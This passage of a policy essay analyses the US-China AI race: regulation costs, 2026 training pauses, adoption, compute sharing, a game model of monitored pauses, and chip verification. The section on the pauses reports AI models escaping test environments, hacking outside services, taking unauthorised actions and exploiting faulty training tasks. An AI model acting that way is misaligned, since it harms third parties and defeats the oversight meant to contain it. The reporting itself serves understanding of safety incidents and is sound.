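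The EU's rules apply to any company that sells in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, so they do little to shift the balance between the United States and China, though a developer may delay its European launch to avoid them. Europe has no lead at the frontier, but it could lose companies. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. He also draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap much more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour markets than on digital regulation.

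China regulates AI services more heavily than many American critics of regulation assume. Abiri reports that Baidu had to delay its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished a security assessment. Most leading models later cleared the assessment within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The government also softened the 2023 measures before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and a requirement that outputs be accurate. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, thinks this leniency was strategic and may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. But the government kept the rules on political content, so it eased only the parts that conflicted with growth.

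China combines these rules with generous support for infrastructure. American Affairs describes a national AI investment fund that starts with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to contribute. It also describes a programme that sends computing work from coastal cities to eight hubs, many of them in energy-rich western provinces. Hangzhou has offered single companies computing vouchers worth up to $1.1 million, and Shanghai covers 80% of some training costs. Spending the whole $8.2 billion on compute at $25,000 per H100-equivalent would add about 330,000 to China's stock of 1.7 million, which would move China ahead by less than a month. A six-month regulatory delay would therefore set China back by more time than the fund could make up, if it held up research as well as release. Provincial money would add to the fund, but scarce chips would limit how much compute the money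 could buy.

The American federal government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure that the models do not unintentionally hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

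Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is unlikely to noticeably reduce the United States' lead. Its weakness is that a company can choose a lenient auditor, so any burden will fall mainly on the companies that take the accord seriously.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

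Two leading American developers paused parts of their work in 2026, though no law required them to. These pauses are the best available evidence of what happens when a frontier company slows down for safety.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
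| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and its Astra model might be a dangerous hacker |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests |
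| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety framework required the slowdown, and that OpenAI told the government voluntarily.

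Anthropic's failures were different. In three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, its models got into real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. In a fourth, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took actions nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to models explaining away evidence that what they took for a simulation was real, and partly to models pursuing a narrow task recklessly. Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks, which reward cheating, contributed. During the freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

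Neither company stopped all work. OpenAI says some research resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused. It also kept adding compute. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter from the same period, announces that the company had joined an 8-gigawatt data-centre project in Ohio. A training pause delays the next model but doesn't shrink the compute advantage that the longer-term lead depends on.

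OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. If OpenAI had made no progress during its two pauses, it would have lost 25 days. The pauses probably set it back less than that, because other work continued, though the longer hold on its largest run would have added some delay. By 1 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown began, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra's safeguards as good enough for release.

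There is no clear sign that the pauses changed either company's position. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might fall behind Anthropic's release schedule, because Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Both companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither gained much on the other. A loss of a few weeks to China would be hard to detect, because the measured gap between Chinese and American models varies by months.

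OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more AI in October than a month earlier. This could suggest a fast recovery, though part of the rise may reflect the return of models that researchers could not use in late September. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The pauses are also weaker evidence about the effects of law than about those of self-restraint. OpenAI could resume work as soon as it was satisfied, whereas a company under a compulsory pause would have to wait for a regulator, who might be slower and would have less to lose from delay. On the other hand, a company that pauses voluntarily risks losing ground to competitors that keep going. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, not just ad hoc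 decisions to slow down.

Permanent safeguards may slow developers more than the pauses did. OpenAI uses automated systems to watch its models for signs of unauthorised behaviour, and it estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A developer that monitored everything at that rate would have only five-sixths of its compute left for other work. At 13-fold annual growth, that is a delay of a little under a month, roughly nine times Alexander's figure for safety rules. The true delay is shorter, since developers don't monitor everything, but his 1% to 2% looks too small for rules that cover training as well as release. OpenAI has asked California to add a monitoring requirement like this to SB 53, which would be little extra burden for OpenAI but a larger one for competitors that don't already monitor their models.

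Some of this spending also protects the lead. As part of security work it began in April, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights, and blocked outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its research systems in September, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could have looked for the same flaws, and stolen weights would have shortened the United States' lead by far more than 11 days.

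## Can faster adoption make up for a smaller buildup?

A state with fewer chips could still gain as much from AI as its rival if its companies and public services used AI more widely. This can work when AI improves slowly, because the follower's models then stay nearly as useful as the leader's. When AI improves quickly, each month of lag is a greater disadvantage, and wide use offers little protection against a sudden military or cyber advantage. Adoption also needs chips, so a severe shortage limits it.

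The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known argument for putting adoption first. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that economic power moves towards the countries that spread a major technology through many industries, no matter who invented it. His theory covers *general-purpose technologies* such as steam power, electricity and probably AI, which keep improving and have uses in most of the economy.

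### How machine tools helped America overtake Britain

Ding's most useful case is the spread of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, between about 1870 and 1914. American manufacturers used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, even though the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Over the same period, the United States overtook Britain in productivity.

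Ding attributes the difference largely to training. American land-grant colleges and technical institutes produced many competent mechanical engineers instead of a small elite, and industry agreed on standard screw threads and other parts. Chemistry followed a similar pattern. Germany had the star inventors, but American universities trained chemical engineers in a common set of methods, which they took into glassmaking, food processing, metallurgy and oil refining.

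Ding also looks at Japan, where inventing was not enough. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread faster through the rest of the economy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan failed simply because it had half as many people as the United States. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match its total output. Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. Japan's total output peaked at 71% of America's, while China's is now around 65%.

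Drezner objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides policy, because governments can't be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and the gains take decades to arrive. Ding replies that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for example by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. His answer to the problem of delay is weaker, and delay matters a great deal to a state that must respond to a rival's buildup within a few years. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it replaces workers rather than requiring them to learn new skills.

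Ding used the argument to propose a national strategy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He thinks American security officials are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when they should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". In earlier work, he recommended more support for community colleges, applied technology centres, and field services that send specialists to help small manufacturers adopt new methods.

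In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) describes a Chinese "diffusion deficit" and does not expect adoption to close China's gap with the United States. He split a global innovation index for 2020 into measures of invention and measures of spread. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention and 47.2 for spread, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. If that still holds, wider use of AI will add to the American advantage.

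But much of Ding's evidence about China dates from 2017 to 2020, and his testimony repeated a claim that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". Epoch AI has since put the average lag at seven months. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment decides the contest but argues that China may already be years ahead, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

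### China's AI+ programme

China's main adoption policy is AI+ (also called AI Plus). The State Council (2025) guidelines cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They list China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. Chips are not on the list, so the programme builds on strengths that a country behind in compute already has.

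The guidelines aim for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They set no number for the integration of AI across the six fields, though summaries sometimes apply these percentages to it. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the government has not explained how it will measure penetration. Smart devices include AI phones, computers, connected cars and home appliances, so China could come much closer to the target as people replace their phones. Companies shipped more than 100 million such devices in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

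Other parts of the programme try to make AI cheaper and easier for firms to use. The government is setting up pilot bases where companies test AI on practical problems and turn what works into standards. More than 30 of these bases existed by December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), written by eight government bodies, is a separate plan for factories.

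AI+ also promotes open-source AI. The guidelines encourage universities to count students' open-source contributions towards their courses and staff contributions towards their evaluations. A factory can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without paying for each use. Developers can also adapt such a model to run on domestic hardware. According to Global Times, an open-source project already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei Ascend systems.

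However, China is still trying to match its rival's buildup. The same guidelines call for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reports that experts find current uses superficial, and that poorly funded local governments and weak venture capital could slow the adoption programme.

### What the adoption figures can and cannot compare

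Official figures for AI adoption in Chinese industry range from 30% to 80%, so they must measure different things. In December 2026, Xinhua reported the planning commission's claim that AI penetration in "key industries" had passed 80%. The industry ministry said adoption among larger manufacturers was above 30%. The ministry had already given a figure "exceeding 30 percent" for large and medium-sized enterprises in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). An industry might count as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, which would explain much of the difference.

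The research firm IDC found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial enterprises were using AI in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). This fivefold rise suggests that many firms had only just begun.

The closest thing to a fair comparison of companies is a survey by the consulting firm KPMG, which asked firms in many countries the same questions in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 81% of the Chinese firms surveyed used AI agents in their IT departments, compared with 69% of the global sample. It gives no separate American figure, so these results do not show whether Chinese companies are ahead of American ones.

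Surveys of individuals use different denominators, so the United States' apparent lead over China may not be real. In late 2025, 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI, while China's 602 million users made up 42.8% of its whole population. If two-thirds of Chinese people are of working age and nine-tenths of the users belong to that group, the comparable Chinese figure is about 58%. Estimates for a single country also vary widely with the method used. Microsoft's figure for working-age Americans is 31.3%.

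Use of generative AI in China has grown quickly since then. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports more than 700 million users by June 2026, about half the population. Around 76% of them mainly ask questions. This may save people time, but it is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around AI.

Evidence about output is even weaker. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports on a survey of 205 executives in China, in which almost half of the companies said returns on AI were below expectations and many could not calculate them clearly. China Innovation Watch cites a 2025 McKinsey survey across 105 countries in which 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but only 6% attributed more than 5% of their operating profit to it. These surveys measure managers' impressions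 and company profits, so they can't show whether either country produces more because of AI.

### How much extra adoption a lag requires

A simple model shows how the speed of progress affects the adoption argument. Suppose two economies are the same size, and each country's total benefit from AI equals the share of firms using it multiplied by the value each user gets. Suppose also that this value grows *g*-fold a year at the frontier. If the follower's models are *L* months behind, each of its users gets less by a factor of *g* to the power *L*/12. To draw level, the follower needs that many times the leader's adoption:

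adoption ratio needed = *g*^(*L*/12)

The table applies this to a leader with 30% adoption. The growth rates are invented, because nobody has good measurements of how fast AI's value to its users grows.

| Growth in value per user | Adoption needed with a 7-month lag | Adoption needed with a 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold a year | 33% | 37% |
| 2-fold a year | 45% | 67% |
| 5-fold a year | 77% | Impossible |
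| 10-fold a year | Impossible | Impossible |

At the slowest growth rate, a follower can make up for a seven-month lag with a few more percentage points of adoption. At tenfold growth, it could not catch up even if every firm used AI. Catching up also gets harder as the leader's adoption rises, because adoption cannot exceed 100%.

The model's estimate of the loss from a lag is too high for ordinary work, because a clerk who summarises letters may gain little from a better AI system, and a factory may take years to reorganise around the one it has. The estimate is too low for jobs where a small difference in capability determines whether AI can do the work at all.

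### Adoption needs chips too

A state that uses AI more widely also needs more inference compute, especially when its users move from asking questions to running agents. Suppose an agent working all day uses as much compute as 1,000 people asking occasional questions. If 1% of China's 700 million users each started running such an agent, total demand would rise about 11-fold. China could come close to its target for devices and still lack the chips to give many workers capable agents.

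Shortages already affect inference. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that companies which had intended to run models on Nvidia's H200 would have to revise their plans after shipments stopped. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* mentions reports that many Chinese AI data centres sit unused. Both could be true if the idle centres have the wrong chips or are in the wrong places, in which case better management would free some capacity.

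Cheaper models help more. China Innovation Watch calculates that DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on large workloads. If the whole difference came from less chip time, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute could run 3.6 times as many tasks as its rival, and one with a sixteenth could run 1.6 times as many. But prices also reflect profit margins, and a weaker model may need several attempts or more human checking. American firms can also download DeepSeek's models, so the savings aren't limited to China.

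Xiang Ligang, a telecom expert, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last but thinks China can match or beat the United States in making practical AI affordable. That seems plausible for translation, customer service and routine factory inspection, but less so for research, where a lab can always use more compute.

### When the frontier matters more than wide use

Anthropic's *2028* paper prioritizes frontier capability, while Ding prioritizes wide use. Much of their disagreement depends on how fast AI will improve and how easily a rival can copy it. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026), an essay by a student fellow at Georgetown, discusses two combinations of these beliefs: fast progress with easy copying, and slow progress with lasting bottlenecks. The table adds the other two.

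| | If copying is easy | If copying is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Put each new model to use before the rival does | Reach the frontier first and protect it |
| Slow progress | Train workers and reorganise firms | Control chips and data centres, and build capacity with allies |

Anthropic's position is strongest in the top right of the table, where a leader could gain a decisive advantage before the follower catches up, and Ding's is strongest in the bottom left. Ding argues that no country has managed to monopolise a foundational technology. Masoud gives the example of Britain, which tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating and largely failed.

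The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Chinese developers copy quickly, which supports Ding, but they still trail by months and depend on foreign chips, which supports Anthropic. A state that doesn't know which combination it faces has reason to invest in adoption, because trained workers and good digital systems are useful in all four. The value of frontier spending depends more on fast progress.

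Ding limits his claim to economic growth. In the 2023 testimony, he said it applies less to military power, where being first may matter more. A cyber agency with a few hundred staff could use a model to break into a rival's systems, even if hardly anyone else in the country used AI. Wide adoption matters more for defence, but only if hospitals and power companies have time to install security patches before an attack.

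Armed forces also have to adopt what their countries invent. Ding notes that a military may be the first to field an advanced system but still take a long time to spread it through its branches. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, treats innovation, military use and economic use as separate races. A country could win the military or economic race with slightly older models, unless the newest model gives its rival an advantage that older models can't defend against.

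### What a state too small to match can do

For most states, the main concern is whether they can keep using AI that others control. Buying access is the cheapest option. A government or company pays only for what it uses and gets better models as suppliers release them. But buyers risk a sudden cut-off, such as the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. They can reduce that risk by keeping contracts with several suppliers and testing an open-weight model as a fallback.

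China is offering itself as one of those suppliers. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) describes a July 2026 plan that includes better access to computing power and support for open-source development. Masoud cites a RAND analysis in which China's share of global language-model use rose from about 3% to 13% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries and states closer to China. An official claim of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models is weaker evidence of use, because one user can download a model many times.

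Sharing compute with allies costs more but can give a small state some say over its supply. Egan recommends that the United States work with Australia and Britain as trusted partners at the frontier, partly because they could help it get around domestic limits on building data centres. A partner with spare land and electricity could ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power in return. Egan would offer most other partners compute below the frontier level, along with useful applications that make them less eager to build their own frontier systems.

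Masoud suggests that allies buy compute together and agree on common security standards. Pooling may lower the price they pay, but it won't make them frontier powers. Ten states that each bought 27,500 H100-equivalents would have 275,000 in total, less than a quarter of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

Domestic capacity can range from a modest research cluster to one of the world's largest sites, as plans in Japan and the United Arab Emirates show.

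| | Japan's Noetra project | The Emirati agreement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | About 27,500 Nvidia chips | A 5-gigawatt campus, and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year |
| Rough cost at $25,000 a chip | $690 million | $12.5 billion for each year's imports |
| Chips as a share of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents | 0.2% | 2.9% for each year's imports |
| Outside control | American jurisdiction over the chips | American approval for the imports |

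The costs are rough minimums, because newer chips cost more than an H100 and do more work. The Emirati figures are also for a plan whose security terms the two governments were still working out in July 2025. With chips as power-efficient as those of early 2026, five gigawatts could run about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as China has on its own soil. This is why Egan wants safeguards to stop Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

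Neither plan would make a country fully independent. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring sovereignty partly as the share of a country's compute that it controls itself. They compare AI to combat aircraft, since an air force that buys foreign jets still depends on the country that makes them. A government should be careful about using that share as a target, because it can rise when a country gives up compute. A state that owns 30,000 chips and rents 70,000 abroad scores 30%. If it cancelled the rentals, it would score 100% but lose most of its compute. Clancy and Naugle also measure total computing power, which would fall in this case.

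A modest cluster makes more sense as insurance. China serves more than 700 million users with between 1.7 million and 6 million H100-equivalents, depending on the estimate and on whether it includes chips abroad. That is roughly 120 to 410 users per H100-equivalent, even though many of the chips do other work. At those ratios, a cluster the size of Japan's could support between 3 million and 11 million people who mostly ask questions. Such a cluster could keep essential services running on an open-weight model during a cut-off, although the data centre could still be physically attacked. Clancy and Naugle point to Iran's use of drones against data centres, a risk that Gulf states in particular must consider.

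A state can also use access to its market as leverage. The European Union makes safety duties a condition of selling AI there, and it could also ask for advance notice of a cut-off or for a model to run on European servers. Larger markets have more leverage. If a developer has $60 billion in yearly sales and keeps half of any extra revenue as profit, a country that accounts for 1% of those sales is worth $300 million a year in profit. The developer would rather leave that country than meet a demand that costs $500 million. A bloc that accounts for 20% of sales is worth $6 billion a year in profit, so the developer would probably comply with the same demand.

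Such leverage works better on companies than on their governments. Anthropic could not have ignored the American order in June, whatever it had promised European customers. A small state that wants reliable access therefore needs a commitment from the supplier's government. It is more likely to get one if it offers something that government needs, such as electricity, chipmaking equipment or a secure place to build.

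## Can a rival's buildup be limited by agreement or by threat?

Two states that would otherwise race can both gain by agreeing to slow down, provided each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Inspectors could probably keep track of most large stocks of AI chips today, but they would find it much harder to prove what the chips are being used for or to find a well-hidden data centre. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project needs no treaty, but it also depends on detection and could start a war. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on compute.

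### Why both sides might agree, and why both might cheat

Gan adds a game to the model of a leader and a follower, in which each government either pauses its AI development or keeps advancing. Each values survival at 1 and full control over the strategic benefits of AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both make the same choice. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10% if both governments pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

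| A country's payoff | If its rival pauses | If its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of keeping 1 for survival and 2 for its half of control. That is worth 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting 0.2 for pausing. Both prefer this to a race, which gives each of them 1.0. But each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing gives it 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. Without monitoring, they therefore race, as in the security dilemma.

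Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat if it exposes a secret advance early enough. The country that had paused then restarts, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of exposure in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. That falls to 2.5, the payoff from honest pausing, when *p* reaches about 32%.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the *response window*, the time a country has to act before a secret advance succeeds. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Setting this to 32% gives

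monitoring needed = 0.383 / *w*

If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. With a 12-month window, the countries need an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times *m*, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86, so both accept. If the window is shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

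An agreement that meets both conditions makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and the expense would be more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. A leading country that finds being overtaken intolerable would probably not sign on these terms.

The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in the game, because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6. But Gan chose milder risks for the game than for the takeoff scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and the agreement can then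 last until month 10.4. The game's values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, so its dates are more useful for comparing the terms of an agreement than for predicting how long a real one would last.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

In Gan's model, a pause stops capability research but not chip deliveries, and each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has more chips than one that starts early, and it takes less time to reach the capability level at which the leader paused.

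| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, both countries would refuse to pay it, even though neither has gained on the other.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A leader that needs two months to restart can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. Gan also considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5.

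In the model, limiting the buildup itself could also help the agreement last. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If neither side added any compute, a secret programme begun in the second year would have no more chips than one begun on the first day, so the response window would not shrink.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need an agreement to last much longer. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Gan's 18.9 months are not directly comparable with this five-year pause, because the pause in the game begins at a lower level of capability. But the comparison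 suggests that Plan A would need limits on new chips, or monitoring that became cheaper or faster as the pause went on.

### Near-equals have less time

Matching a rival's buildup makes a later pause harder to police. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, and the agreement can last at most 18.9 months. It can last only until month 8 if the follower's research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and until month 2.5 at 42%. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much.

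If China's own research runs at 25% to 38% of the American speed, as its compute suggests, Gan's cases imply an agreement that lasts until sometime between month 4 and month 10.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is worth little. Gan finds that the agreement can't start if a six-month lead would be decisive, but that it can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months to build.

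The game assumes that both countries already want an agreement, but a leader that expects to stay far ahead may see no reason to negotiate. A matching buildup by the follower, or a credible plan for one, could give it a reason.

### What naval limits did

After the First World War, the major naval powers limited a battleship buildup by agreement. The United States had begun a huge building programme in 1916, and Britain could not afford to outbuild it. In 1922 the two countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with Japan, France and Italy. The treaty stopped most battleship construction for ten years and set long-term ceilings on battleship tonnage of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

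The limits on battleships largely held, partly because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many cruisers of about that size. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the system, and the limits on tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936.

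The treaty saved its members a great deal of money for over a decade, but it ended because Japan wanted to expand. A limit on AI training runs might similarly shift competition to inference or to clusters just below the threshold. A ton of battleship also stayed roughly as useful from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability halves about every eight months, so a fixed cap on compute would allow eight times as much effective compute after two years.

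### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

An agreement on AI would ideally ban dangerous development, but nobody knows how to define or measure that well enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore focuses instead on checking that chips are not being used for large training runs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The table combines its assessment with the readiness ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

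| What inspectors would check | Main method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre | Feasible while few firms can make them |
| Declared data centres | Inspectors, cameras, billing records and power meters | Usable now for coarse checks |
| The work that chips are doing | Classify it by power use and network traffic | Works with cooperative operators |
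| The amount of computing each chip has done | Meters built into the chip | Up to four years of development, then about four more to spread |
| Hidden data centres | Satellites, power records and informers | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |

Tracking new chips depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could never match the American or Chinese buildup. South Korea is home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. All three governments would have to let inspectors in, which gives them some say over the terms. Inspectors would also need access to China's chip plants. Huawei makes less than 1 million H100-equivalents a year, but a tenth of that could fill a large secret data centre.

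Telling training apart from other work is less certain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, if its errors were evenly spread, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to address disguise by recording the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws during training, inference and other tasks, including training hidden inside declared inference. These measurements come from test hardware, though, and a real data centre has thousands of chips.

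Meters on the chips would give better evidence, but they will not be ready soon. If chipmakers started work now, the meters could come into wide use sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be in time for Plan A's pause but not for the agreement that comes before it.

Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites need large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site a tenth that size looks much more like an ordinary building, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked to conceal them.

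A site of that size could be enough to break an agreement. The follower in Gan's main example does research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's research compute. If American developers put half of the country's 12.3 million H100-equivalents into research, 1.7% of that is about 105,000. For a single developer with 1.2 million that also puts half into research, the figure is about 10,000. Better algorithms would also make smaller sites dangerous. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 12,500 in two years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that a secret data centre could also undermine a ban on certain research, by developing new methods and training models with them.

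Openness also creates security risks that Gan's price for monitoring does not include. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to reveal cheating can also expose a state to attack. An inspector who learns where a rival keeps its chips and how it powers them also learns which sites to bomb. Inspectors inside an AI company might also learn its training methods, which would help a follower catch up and shorten the response window.

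Engineers are trying to reduce this cost by checking data centres from the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would sit on the link between a data centre and the internet and record traffic for later checks. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is for inspectors to cut the power to a whole site and confirm that it stays off. This is cruder but more dependable, and it would also stop the site's ordinary work for customers.

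### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that cannot get an agreement might try to limit its rival by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not try.

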